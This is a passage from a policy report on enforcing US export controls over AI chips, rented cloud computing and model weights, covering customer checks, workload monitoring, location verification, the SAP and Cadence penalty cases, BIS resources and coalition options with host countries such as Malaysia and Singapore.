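| | Power use | Operator and electricity company | Roughly, from satellite images; meter readings need local help |
| | Network traffic | Provider and network carriers | Volumes on the same terms as bills; encryption usually hides the contents |
| | Workload patterns | Provider, if it records them | Same as bills |
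| Transfer of weights | Access logs | Developer, or whoever hosts the file | By subpoena from an American company, seldom from a foreign one |

Shipments leave the most evidence because several companies and at least one government handle the goods. BIS makes exporters keep records for five years, so it can ask Nvidia which serial numbers went to which buyer. An officer can compare that list with the servers in the data center, but a visit only shows where the chips were that day. US customs has no record of chips that went from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States.

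The most useful record of a rental is the bill, though it is weak evidence of the customer's real identity. Whether investigators can obtain such records depends more on the provider's nationality than on the location of the chips. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order American providers to hand over customer data that they store abroad. An American company in Johor would have to comply, but a Singaporean competitor could often refuse unless it had promised access as a condition of a licence.

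Power use can reveal a huge campus, but not a cluster near the November rule's threshold. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 95 of them need:

95 × 10 kW = 950 kW, or just under 1 megawatt

Cooling adds to this, but a tenant of that size would still be invisible from outside a campus that uses hundreds of megawatts.

A transfer of weights is even harder to detect. A one-terabyte file is no larger than an ordinary backup, so network traffic alone is weak evidence of a transfer. An access log may show which account copied the file and when, but only if the company keeps one and the person who copied the file could not alter it. It also does not record any copies made after the file leaves the company's systems.

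### Know-your-customer checks

The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 would have made American companies that rent out raw computing power check their foreign customers, much as banks do. Their foreign resellers would have had to follow the same steps:

1. The provider finds out whether the customer is foreign.
2. It collects the customer's name, address, source of payment, contact details and internet addresses.
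3. It verifies the customer's identity, and has a procedure for refusing or closing the account if it cannot.
4. If the customer is a company, the provider identifies the people who control it or own at least 25 per cent of it.
5. It keeps these records for two years after the account closes and certifies its checks to the department every year.
6. It reports any foreign customer that trains a large AI model with the potential to help in cyberattacks, normally within 15 days.

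The identity checks were based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting duty was based on one that President Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule on either part.

BIS has instead made such checks a condition of permission to buy chips. In October 2024 it created a scheme to approve foreign data centres in advance. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers, and that the host country had to promise to keep the technology safe. The Trump administration has applied many of the Diffusion Rule's customer checks through individual licences and agreements with particular countries, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Key US Export Controls Considerations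 for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). This approach covers foreign operators, which the 2024 proposal mostly did not.

The 2024 checks would also have been poorly suited to the rule BIS now has to enforce. They were designed to identify the people behind an account, while § 744.24 depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A large Chinese company with many small shareholders may have no owner with more than 25 per cent. A provider therefore has to trace companies as well as people. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* advises exporters to do so before they ship.

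### How ownership and resale hide a headquarters

A data centre has more difficulty identifying a Chinese customer when the reseller supplies that customer through another company. Suppose a Singaporean reseller supplies a trading company in Thailand, which supplies a developer in Beijing. The data centre checks the reseller and correctly finds a Singaporean company with Singaporean owners. Even if the reseller honestly names the Thai company as its customer, the data centre depends on how carefully the reseller checked that company.

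Layered ownership causes a similar problem within a single customer. A company registry usually names only the next owner up. If that owner is in another country, the provider has to search a second registry, and one registry closed to the public can stop the search. According to the research company Kharon, BIS has acknowledged that exporters face "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data."

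Even complete ownership records may not settle whether a customer counts as Chinese. If three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20 per cent of a Singaporean cloud customer, Chinese owners hold 60 per cent, but the customer may have no Chinese parent. BIS's 2025 rule on companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, later suspended, avoided this problem by adding the listed owners' stakes together. According to the National Law Review, the rule also required an exporter that knew of a listed owner, but could not establish the size of the stake, to resolve the doubt or apply for a licence. A similar duty would be sensible for large rentals, because under § 744.24 a provider that asks reasonable questions and finds nothing can go ahead.

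### Telling training from other workloads

Different programs use chips, memory and electricity in different patterns, which may reveal what a customer is doing. Bogdan Copos and Sean Peisert tested this in *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) by measuring the power consumption of a rack of computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran scientific programs. Their method detected particular programs with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found) of up to 95 per cent.

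The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge, published by Benny Tang and colleagues in 2022, presents a dataset of more than 3,000 AI training runs, with readings such as chip activity, memory use and temperature. From about a minute of readings, standard methods could identify with around 90 per cent accuracy which of 26 neural network designs a job was training.

Both results are encouraging, but neither shows that a provider can reliably identify a frontier training run. The method had already learned the programs in the Berkeley test, and the MIT jobs were all training, so the MIT results do not show whether software can tell training from inference. The users also had no reason to disguise their work.

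High accuracy can still produce many false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are large training runs, and a classifier is right about 95 per cent of them and 95 per cent of everything else:

True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

About five out of six alarms would be false. A provider could avoid most of these false alarms by checking only customers whose bills show that they rent many chips.

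Changes in how developers train models make it harder to tell training from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training producing answers that another program scores, and the chips' activity during this work looks much like their activity when serving users. A classifier built on data from older training runs could easily mistake this kind of training for inference.

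For the November rule this matters less than it seems, because the threshold counts chips and applies to training and inference alike. A provider mainly needs to know the type of work if a customer claims the exemption for recommender systems, or if BIS suspects that a model is for an army. A developer could also keep records for inspectors. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the training runs that the owner had declared. If 1 per cent of the chips had worked on an undeclared run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time:

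1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This would give much stronger evidence than power readings do, but the chips would need tamper-resistant software and the inspectors would need access to the building.

### Verifying where a chip is

Researchers have also proposed that chips prove their location. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne describe one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that takes 5 milliseconds there and back must come from within 500 km:

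200 km × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km

Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 38 milliseconds to make the round trip. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it cannot be in Shanghai. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because a congested network or a deliberate delay can make a nearby chip seem far away. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it elsewhere.

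In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location partly from such delays. This helps operators that want to prove their honesty, but smugglers will not install it. The Chip Security Act would make tracking compulsory. On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive was due to testify to Congress, Nvidia announced wider export control and national security programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

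Location checks would make smuggling much harder to hide, but they would do little about rental. If a chip in Johor served a developer in Beijing, a location check would correctly show that the chip was in Johor. Identifying the developer would still require checks on customers.

### SAP's cloud customers in Iran

The best-documented case involving cloud access is that of SAP, a German business software company. Between about 2011 and 2017, its cloud subsidiaries let about 2,360 users in Iran use services on computers in the United States. SAP and its partners also supplied software, upgrades and patches to users in Iran more than 20,000 times between 2010 and 2017, according to the Justice Department's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products*. Most of the downloads went to 14 companies that SAP's partners knew were fronts for Iranian owners.

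SAP had several chances to stop this. Its auditors warned in 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2014 that it did not check users' internet addresses, which would have shown that some were in Iran, but SAP introduced the check only in 2015. OFAC (2021), the Treasury's sanctions office, also found that some SAP partners advertised their Iranian business on their websites, and that SAP did not properly investigate whistleblowers' claims about front companies. When SAP bought the cloud subsidiaries, it learned that some had no sanctions checks, but let them keep operating separately.

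The case came to light because SAP reported itself. In April 2021 it agreed to pay $3.29 million to the Commerce Department and $5.14 million to the Justice Department, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson. OFAC set its own penalty at $2.13 million, out of a maximum of $56 million for the violations it identified, and counted SAP's payments to the two departments towards it. SAP also spent more than $27 million on better checks. The Justice Department agreed not to prosecute SAP in return for the company's disclosure and cooperation.

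The SAP case is a weaker precedent for rented chips than it first appears. Sanctions on Iran cover services, so OFAC could penalise the sale of cloud subscriptions itself, though these made up only eight of the 190 sales it listed. BIS said its own allegations concerned exports of software, upgrades and patches, so the case did not contradict its letters on cloud services. The case does show that an American regulator can penalise a foreign company for giving customers remote access if the law covers services.

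### Cadence's customer with two names

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 BIS blacklisted China's National University of Defense Technology because it believed the university's supercomputers supported nuclear weapons research. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university, using the name Central South CAD Center for it. Staff installed hardware on campus, and university employees downloaded software and design technology from Cadence's online portals.

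There were warning signs inside Cadence. Its export control officer told colleagues about the blacklisting on the day it happened. A few months later, the head of sales in China advised staff to use the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive", according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. The customer's address should also have raised questions. In a court filing, the Justice Department said Cadence's database listed the customer at 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, and the university had an address at 54 Deya Road in the same city.

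Cadence froze the account in September 2020 but then agreed to transfer the contracts to Phytium, a chip company with close links to the university. BIS (2025) valued the exports to the alias at $45.3 million and imposed a $95 million penalty. Cadence also agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiracy. After the agencies credited each other's fines, the company had to pay more than $140 million in total.

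Cadence did not report itself, and the Justice Department has not said what prompted the investigation. Cadence told investors it received a subpoena from BIS in February 2021, the month its transfers to Phytium stopped. In both cases, the published evidence came mainly from emails, audits, customer records and download logs, and nothing suggests that technical monitoring of workloads was involved. Investigators may therefore learn more from company insiders than from better classifiers. Senators Rounds and Warner proposed in 2025 to pay whistleblowers a share of the fines for export violations.

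BIS does not appear to have penalised any company solely for renting out computing power, which is unsurprising because most such rentals needed no licence before November 2026. The investigation into Megaspeed could become the first major case, but it also concerns where the company's chips went.

### Whether the penalties deter

Cadence's penalties were about three times the value of its exports to the alias. If all $45.3 million had been profit, a company that cared only about money would still have expected to lose whenever its chance of being caught exceeded about a third:

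45.3 ÷ 140 ≈ 0.32

The real profit was smaller, so a lower chance of being caught would have been enough to deter the company. But the sales staff who made the decisions earned commissions while the company paid the fine, so they had much less reason to worry.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that penalties had been "anemic" before the Trump administration (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026), but this overlooks the $300 million penalty BIS imposed on Seagate in 2023. Penalties have nevertheless been rising, and pending legislation could raise them further, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

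A higher fine may not deter a small foreign operator with no American assets, because it can close and leave the fine unpaid. The Bureau of Industry and Security can make a stronger threat by cutting off the operator's supply of chips, and it can also put pressure on the host country. The November rule lists import restrictions and tighter chip licensing among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, which gives those countries a reason to let inspectors in.

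Self-reporting can also reveal violations that officials would miss. Under the Justice Department policy that applied to SAP, a company that discloses a wilful violation can normally expect to avoid prosecution and pay no more than it gained. In the May 2026 guidance, BIS pointed exporters to its own disclosure procedure. Disclosure appeals only to companies that think BIS might otherwise catch them, so self-reporting works best alongside inspections.

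### Staff, money and sites

BIS is small for this task. It had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to Congress's audit office, GAO. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last done bureau-wide planning in 2016.

BIS asked for $303 million and 830 positions for fiscal 2026. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that Congress gave it $235 million. For fiscal 2027, BIS is asking for $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents and 38 engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

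The most relevant staff are the export control officers who work abroad and visit buyers. There were 12 in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). There were 25 by the time of the 2027 budget request, and BIS wants more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. These officers cover every kind of controlled product, including machine tools and aircraft parts.

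No complete public list shows which foreign data centres hold controlled chips, but ChinaTalk's estimate of remote access gives a rough idea of how many there might be. If Chinese companies rented the million H100-equivalents in clusters of 10,000, there would be about 100 sites, a manageable four for each of the 25 officers. If they spread the same computing power over some 1,350 clusters just below the threshold, each officer would have 54 sites. Those clusters might be lawful, but officers would have to visit many of them to learn whether they were really separate. They would also need to check data centres that claim to have no Chinese customers.

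Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House committee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This is plausible, since the new agents and overseas officers would cost $151.9 million and Cadence alone paid more than $140 million. But expected fines would be a bad basis for choosing cases, because large American companies can pay them, while the operators most likely to hide a Chinese customer may be small, foreign and unable to pay.

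### Privacy and cost

Cloud customers have good reasons to object to monitoring. The MIT results suggest that a minute of readings can reveal what kind of model a customer is training. This information is useful to regulators, but also to providers that build competing models, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft do. Foreign customers may also worry that an American provider will pass their information to the US government. Location checks raise similar suspicions. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown features in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had them.

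These objections are much stronger against monitoring workloads than against checking who the customer is. To apply the November threshold, a provider needs to know who owns the customer, how many chips are involved and where any linked sites are. It does not need to look at the data or the model, and it already has the number of chips for billing. BIS would lose little if it asked only for these facts and sought more detailed records when it had a specific reason to suspect a violation. Operators could help by keeping the computing power they supply to Chinese companies separate from the rest, as Morrison Foerster suggests they consider. An inspector could then examine that part of the system without seeing other customers' records.

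Cost is a weak objection for large customers. At $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year:

760 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $13.3 million

A provider can afford to spend several days checking a customer worth that much. The 2024 proposal would have required checks on every foreign account, even that of a student renting one chip for an afternoon, for whom the cost is much harder to justify. A limit well below the November threshold, perhaps 100 chips, would spare most customers the checks and still let providers notice when several medium-sized accounts have the same owner.

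Small providers would still struggle, because they need much of the same legal advice and ownership data as large ones but have fewer customers to pay for it. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes BIS as emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposes steps to keep the burden manageable. BIS could start cheaply by publishing worked examples of linked data centres and saying how far up a chain of resellers a provider must look. This guidance would help honest operators comply and make it harder for others to claim they misunderstood the rule.

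## Whether a coalition could coordinate these controls

BIS would need far fewer officers abroad if governments also checked the data centres they host. Those governments could also require licences under their own laws, so American rules would no longer override local choices. The number of governments that would have to agree depends on whether the aim is to control chips, rented computing power or model weights.

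### The states that matter

Five governments could together control the supply of advanced AI chips outside China. TSMC fabricates nearly all of these chips in Taiwan, mostly to American designs. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make their high-bandwidth memory. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies supply other equipment and chemicals that are hard to replace. Germany's cooperation would also be useful, because Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors there.

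Many more countries host the finished chips. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States alone had about three-quarters of the computing power in its dataset of large AI clusters, and China 15 per cent.

Even so, a fairly small host could undermine a coalition. ChinaTalk's central estimate of the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad is 1,026,000 H100-equivalents. If a server with eight H100s draws 10 kilowatts, they need:

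1,026,000 ÷ 8 × 10 kW ≈ 1,280,000 kW, or about 1.3 gigawatts

A coalition of every host country except one could still fail, because the remaining country might have room for the whole Chinese trade in rented computing power. Malaysia's 117 data centres, for example, have a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). That figure includes approved projects that may never be finished, but the whole Chinese trade would take up less than 6 per cent of it.

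The Oxford study found that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. The United States could regulate most of the non-Chinese share by itself, but customers it cut off could go to smaller providers in Singapore, Japan or the Gulf.

Controls on model weights would need the cooperation of even fewer countries. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. The best closed models are still American and the best open-weight ones are mostly Chinese, so a control on leading weights depends mainly on the United States and on China, the target of the present controls.

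| What the coalition controls | Governments it needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | China's own production |
| Data centres | About 30 hosts, and any country that becomes one | A single host outside the coalition could take the whole trade |
| Cloud companies | United States, and the home states of smaller providers | Chinese providers, and new companies in other states |
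| Leading model weights | United States and China | Any other state whose developers catch up |

Host countries cannot make the chips themselves, so the five governments in the first row could require them to supervise rentals before they receive any more. This would let a small coalition influence many countries. It works only for future chips, and only while Chinese chips remain a poor substitute.

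### Matching controls outside Wassenaar

Wassenaar is a poor place to build such a coalition. Taiwan and the five countries in the November rule are not members. Russia can veto any new entry, and it has little reason to help because many other members have imposed sweeping export controls on it since 2022. Members still agree on some changes, most recently in December 2025. But the process is slow even without a hostile member, and correcting the entries on intrusion software took four years. Wassenaar's lists could include weights, but members would have to widen the arrangement's purpose before it could cover rentals.

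Since 2024, a group of like-minded states has avoided the veto by writing nearly identical controls into their national laws. France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the United States added controls on quantum computers that year, and several also added technology for advanced chips. The quantum controls start at 34 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, combined with a low error rate. Journalists noticed the same unusual number in several countries' rules, but no government had publicly explained its origin.

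The United States also rewarded states that took part. In September 2024 BIS created a licence exception for countries that had introduced equivalent controls. Once a country has a matching control on an item, BIS records this in a published table, and American companies can generally send the item there without applying for a licence.

EU members can join such a group individually. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights, and Article 10 lets other members apply the same control to exports from their own territory. The EU added several of these items to its common list in 2025.

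This method would suit model weights fairly well, because governments could copy one definition into a dozen national lists. But states adopt the entries months or years apart, and nothing obliges them to tell one another about refusals, so a company that one government has turned down can try another. None of the matching controls so far covers remote access or the weights of general-purpose models.

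### What allied law already allows

Suppose that in each of five allied countries, one company wants to rent chips in Johor to a commercial developer in Beijing, and another wants to send that developer a closed model's weights. No weapons programme or army is involved. The five governments would differ mainly over the rental.

| State | Could it license the rental? | Could it license the weights? |
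|---|---|---|
| Germany | Probably, by ordinance | Yes, by adding them to its national list |
| Japan | Probably, by cabinet order | Yes, by cabinet order |
| United Kingdom | Probably, by ministerial order | Probably, by ministerial order |
| Netherlands | Probably not, unless there is an international agreement | Yes, by ministerial regulation |
| South Korea | Probably only with new legislation | Yes, if other states coordinate the control |

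Germany has the broadest power. Its Foreign Trade and Payments Act counts services as foreign trade and lets the government restrict transactions by ordinance to protect essential security interests. But a provider could challenge such an ordinance under EU law, because trade policy is largely an EU responsibility.

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets ministers require permission for "service transactions" between residents and non-residents. The term covers supplying labour or benefits, which is broad enough to include renting out computing power. Ministers need a reason to impose the requirement, such as a treaty, a joint international effort for peace or a cabinet decision that Japan's security demands it. Japan has mostly used this power for sanctions, and a coalition agreement would make it easier to use for computing power.

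In the United Kingdom, the Export Control Act 2002 defines technical assistance to include services that can be used in connection with the use of any goods. Renting out a chip fits this definition much better than the EU's. Ministers would have to show that the rental could harm national security or another interest listed in the Act.

**The Netherlands** could list weights under Article 9, as it has already done with some chipmaking machines. Its law on strategic services follows the EU's categories, which leave out commercial rentals. Dutch sanctions law can restrict services to carry out international agreements on peace and security, so a formal coalition agreement might let the Netherlands restrict those rentals.

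South Korea's Foreign Trade Act used to tie its control list to the multilateral export control regimes. A 2024 amendment also allowed the list to follow comparable arrangements that states make outside those regimes. The list covers goods and technology, so requiring a licence for rented computing power would probably take another amendment.

These are interpretations of broad statutes that no government has yet applied to an ordinary cloud rental. The European controls on weights would also have gaps. If Germany listed weights and Estonia did not, a developer could send the file to Estonia and export it from there, unless the developer or the German authorities knew from the start that the file was going outside the EU.

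### How the five countries responded

The United States announced its November rule instead of negotiating a common control, and threatened countries that tolerate evasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it might respond with import restrictions, tighten chip licensing, downgrade a country's status under US export rules, and blacklist the foreign companies involved.

Malaysia's position changed within days. On 12 November, before the rule appeared, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. He could not see which law it had broken if it had bought chips for its own data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysia's permits do leave this gap, because they cover only shipments.

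By 18 November Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit, and Johari was telling data centres to comply with the American rule. He said he had seen no evidence of illegal re-exports and wanted anyone alleging them to provide the shipping manifests, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The next day his deputy told parliament that the government would review past chip shipments with help from customs, Alhadjri and Zain (2026) reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*.

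Malaysia went further after 23 November, when BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Mustaffa reports that the trade ministry had data centres told not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. An Entity List entry mainly restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, so the Malaysian notice restricts services more than the American listing does. But the notice names only those seven companies, so it would not cover a new reseller.

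Malaysia has a lot to lose in a dispute with either the United States or China. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with about RM38 billion each. A former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity that companies have signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new rules.

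Johari is also considering a law to monitor data centres. Applicants would have to disclose who will operate a site, where it is and how many GPUs they are bringing in. This would give Malaysia a register of chips. On 1 December it was still asking Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia's chips because it lacked proper records, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). But the register would not show who was renting the chips unless the law also made operators report their customers.

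"We do not enforce America's export controls," Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November, according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026). He offered instead to share information and work out a mechanism for the United States to do its own enforcement. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reported that the prime minister had already said Singapore could facilitate American checks on how companies use the chips. This offer is substantial because BIS officers cannot enter a foreign data centre without local consent.

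Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed covers possible false declarations about servers. The Ministry of Home Affairs complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, according to *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026). The prime minister said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go on to other countries, according to *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (CNA, 2026). Singapore can inspect its own data centres, but it often cannot tell where the other chips ended up.

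Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, urged data centres to know their customers and what those customers use the computing power for. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) calls the second principle "Know Your Customer's Workload". It goes beyond what the American threshold requires, but for now it is advice, with no stated penalty. The ministry also planned to agree a common position within the government and to ask Washington how licensing would work.

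Thailand's Commerce Ministry stressed that the rule requires case-by-case licences and does not ban imports. It said only 0.7 per cent of Thailand's chip imports come from the United States, Bangkokbiznews reported. That figure is only partly reassuring, because American jurisdiction also covers chips made in Taiwan. The Finance Ministry expected slower deliveries but thought the rule could help bring order to the Thai industry, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026). The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) points out that the exemption for American companies could give them an advantage over local data centres.

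Brazil does not appear to have announced new checks on data centres. It has less experience as a chip hub than Singapore or Malaysia, but ByteDance is backing a very large data centre in the state of Ceará. Much of that site's work may fall under the exemption for recommender systems. A law Brazil passed in April 2025 also allows it to retaliate against unilateral trade measures.

None of the five countries appears to require a licence for remote access. But in late November, Dell, Supermicro and other server makers told customers in four of them (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) that Nvidia was not allowing their orders to ship, according to Antara News, which cites the Financial Times. The rule does not require a halt, so honest buyers were going without chips because Nvidia no longer wanted to take the risk.

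### Pressure, agreement and Pax Silica

Under pressure, Malaysia opened an investigation it had just ruled out and Singapore offered access to its data centres, all within two weeks. Negotiation might not have achieved this in two years. But these governments mostly promised to help the United States apply its own rule, and did not adopt controls that would continue if the United States changed its policy. They also cannot find hidden customers without better information, some of which the United States holds and has not shared.

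The United States has combined pressure and agreement before, to control exports of chipmaking equipment. In January 2023 it agreed with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict these exports. Washington had made clear that it might otherwise extend its own rules to Japanese and Dutch machines. Both countries then wrote controls into national law. When BIS claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from about thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Japanese and Dutch companies kept dealing with their own governments, and the United States got controls that did not depend entirely on its own jurisdiction.

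BIS could make a similar offer to data-centre hosts. A country that licensed large rentals and let inspectors in could be exempt from the requirement that now applies to all five. The exemption would give Malaysia a much stronger reason to agree than praise would. But this deal would be harder to reach than the one with the Netherlands, because Malaysia would be turning away paying customers, while ASML's buyers have no close competitor to switch to.

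Malaysia promised in its October 2025 trade agreement with the United States to align with American export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them. The text refers to Malaysia's own legal procedures, so it does not by itself create a licence requirement in Johor. The agreement could take effect only after both countries completed their domestic steps.

The most prominent grouping is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Its first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Australia and Israel. Taiwan and the Netherlands took part in the first meeting without signing. The declaration is not legally binding. It refers to protecting sensitive technology and building trusted data centres and models, but it does not commit any member to require export licences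 for remote access or model weights.

Membership did not keep Singapore off the American list of five less than a year later. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state behind Pax Silica, said on 1 December 2026 that he wanted Singapore "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reported that he made a similar offer to Indonesia and added that only trusted partners would keep their access to American technology. Helberg did not say which customers a data centre would have to check or what a compliant country would get in return. A standard that specified both would be Pax Silica's first real commitment on rented computing power.

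Ng reports that Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, wants a "coalition of the willing" on AI risks and compares it to how states and companies share responsibility for aviation safety. Her example, a joint call with Norway and Finland, concerns matters such as reporting safety incidents. States may find it much easier to agree on such matters than on which customers to refuse.

### Proposals for wider agreements

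Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a certification system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would check whether each country supervises AI properly, without inspecting individual companies. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips. To keep its certificate, Malaysia might have to license large rentals of computing power and show that it enforced the rule.

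Certification would solve the problem of a single host staying out, because that host would lose its chips and some of its export markets. It would also treat all hosts by one standard, unlike an American list of five. The import ban looks much harder to apply, because so many companies now use AI that customs officers could hardly tell which goods the ban covered.

The proposal borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The threat of being listed is effective, but the consequences can be harsh. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when the task force puts it on the "grey list". Countries with few trained officials would find certification hardest, and they would have had little say in writing the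 standard.

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, published a much stricter draft treaty in 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor its use. Renting chips would no longer be a way around the rules, because the limit would apply regardless of who owned the chips or paid for them.

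The draft's limit is 16 H100s, while the November rule's threshold is about 760, nearly 48 times as high. The lower limit would cover many universities and ordinary companies, and it would require the United States and China to accept inspections of their most valuable industry. The draft makes sense only to someone who thinks the danger from more capable AI is extreme. It would also do little about the weights of existing models, which people could keep copying.

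*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, pays more attention to weights. It recommends that states track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, and that they guard the weights of the most dangerous models against theft. The paper predicts that the United States and China will remain rivals but argues that both have an interest in keeping such models away from terrorists, just as the Cold War powers had an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

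In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to non-proliferation as a whole. They argue that it becomes harder to enforce as the cost of building a given model falls, and that it concentrates AI in a few companies, so a failure or theft at one of them would do more damage. They would rather strengthen defences, for example by using AI to find and fix software flaws. Falling costs are a strong objection to a permanent ban on a fixed level of ability, but a weaker one to a control that only delays the spread of a new model, since the delay gives defenders time to fix those flaws.

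An agreement limited to model weights would still depend on China, because Chinese companies publish their best models, partly to win users abroad, and would have to withhold the most dangerous ones. China might agree if it came to fear what its own citizens or foreign terrorists could do with those models. It would be much less likely to sign an agreement that also kept its companies from renting chips, so a coalition that wants both controls may have to negotiate them separately, with different members.
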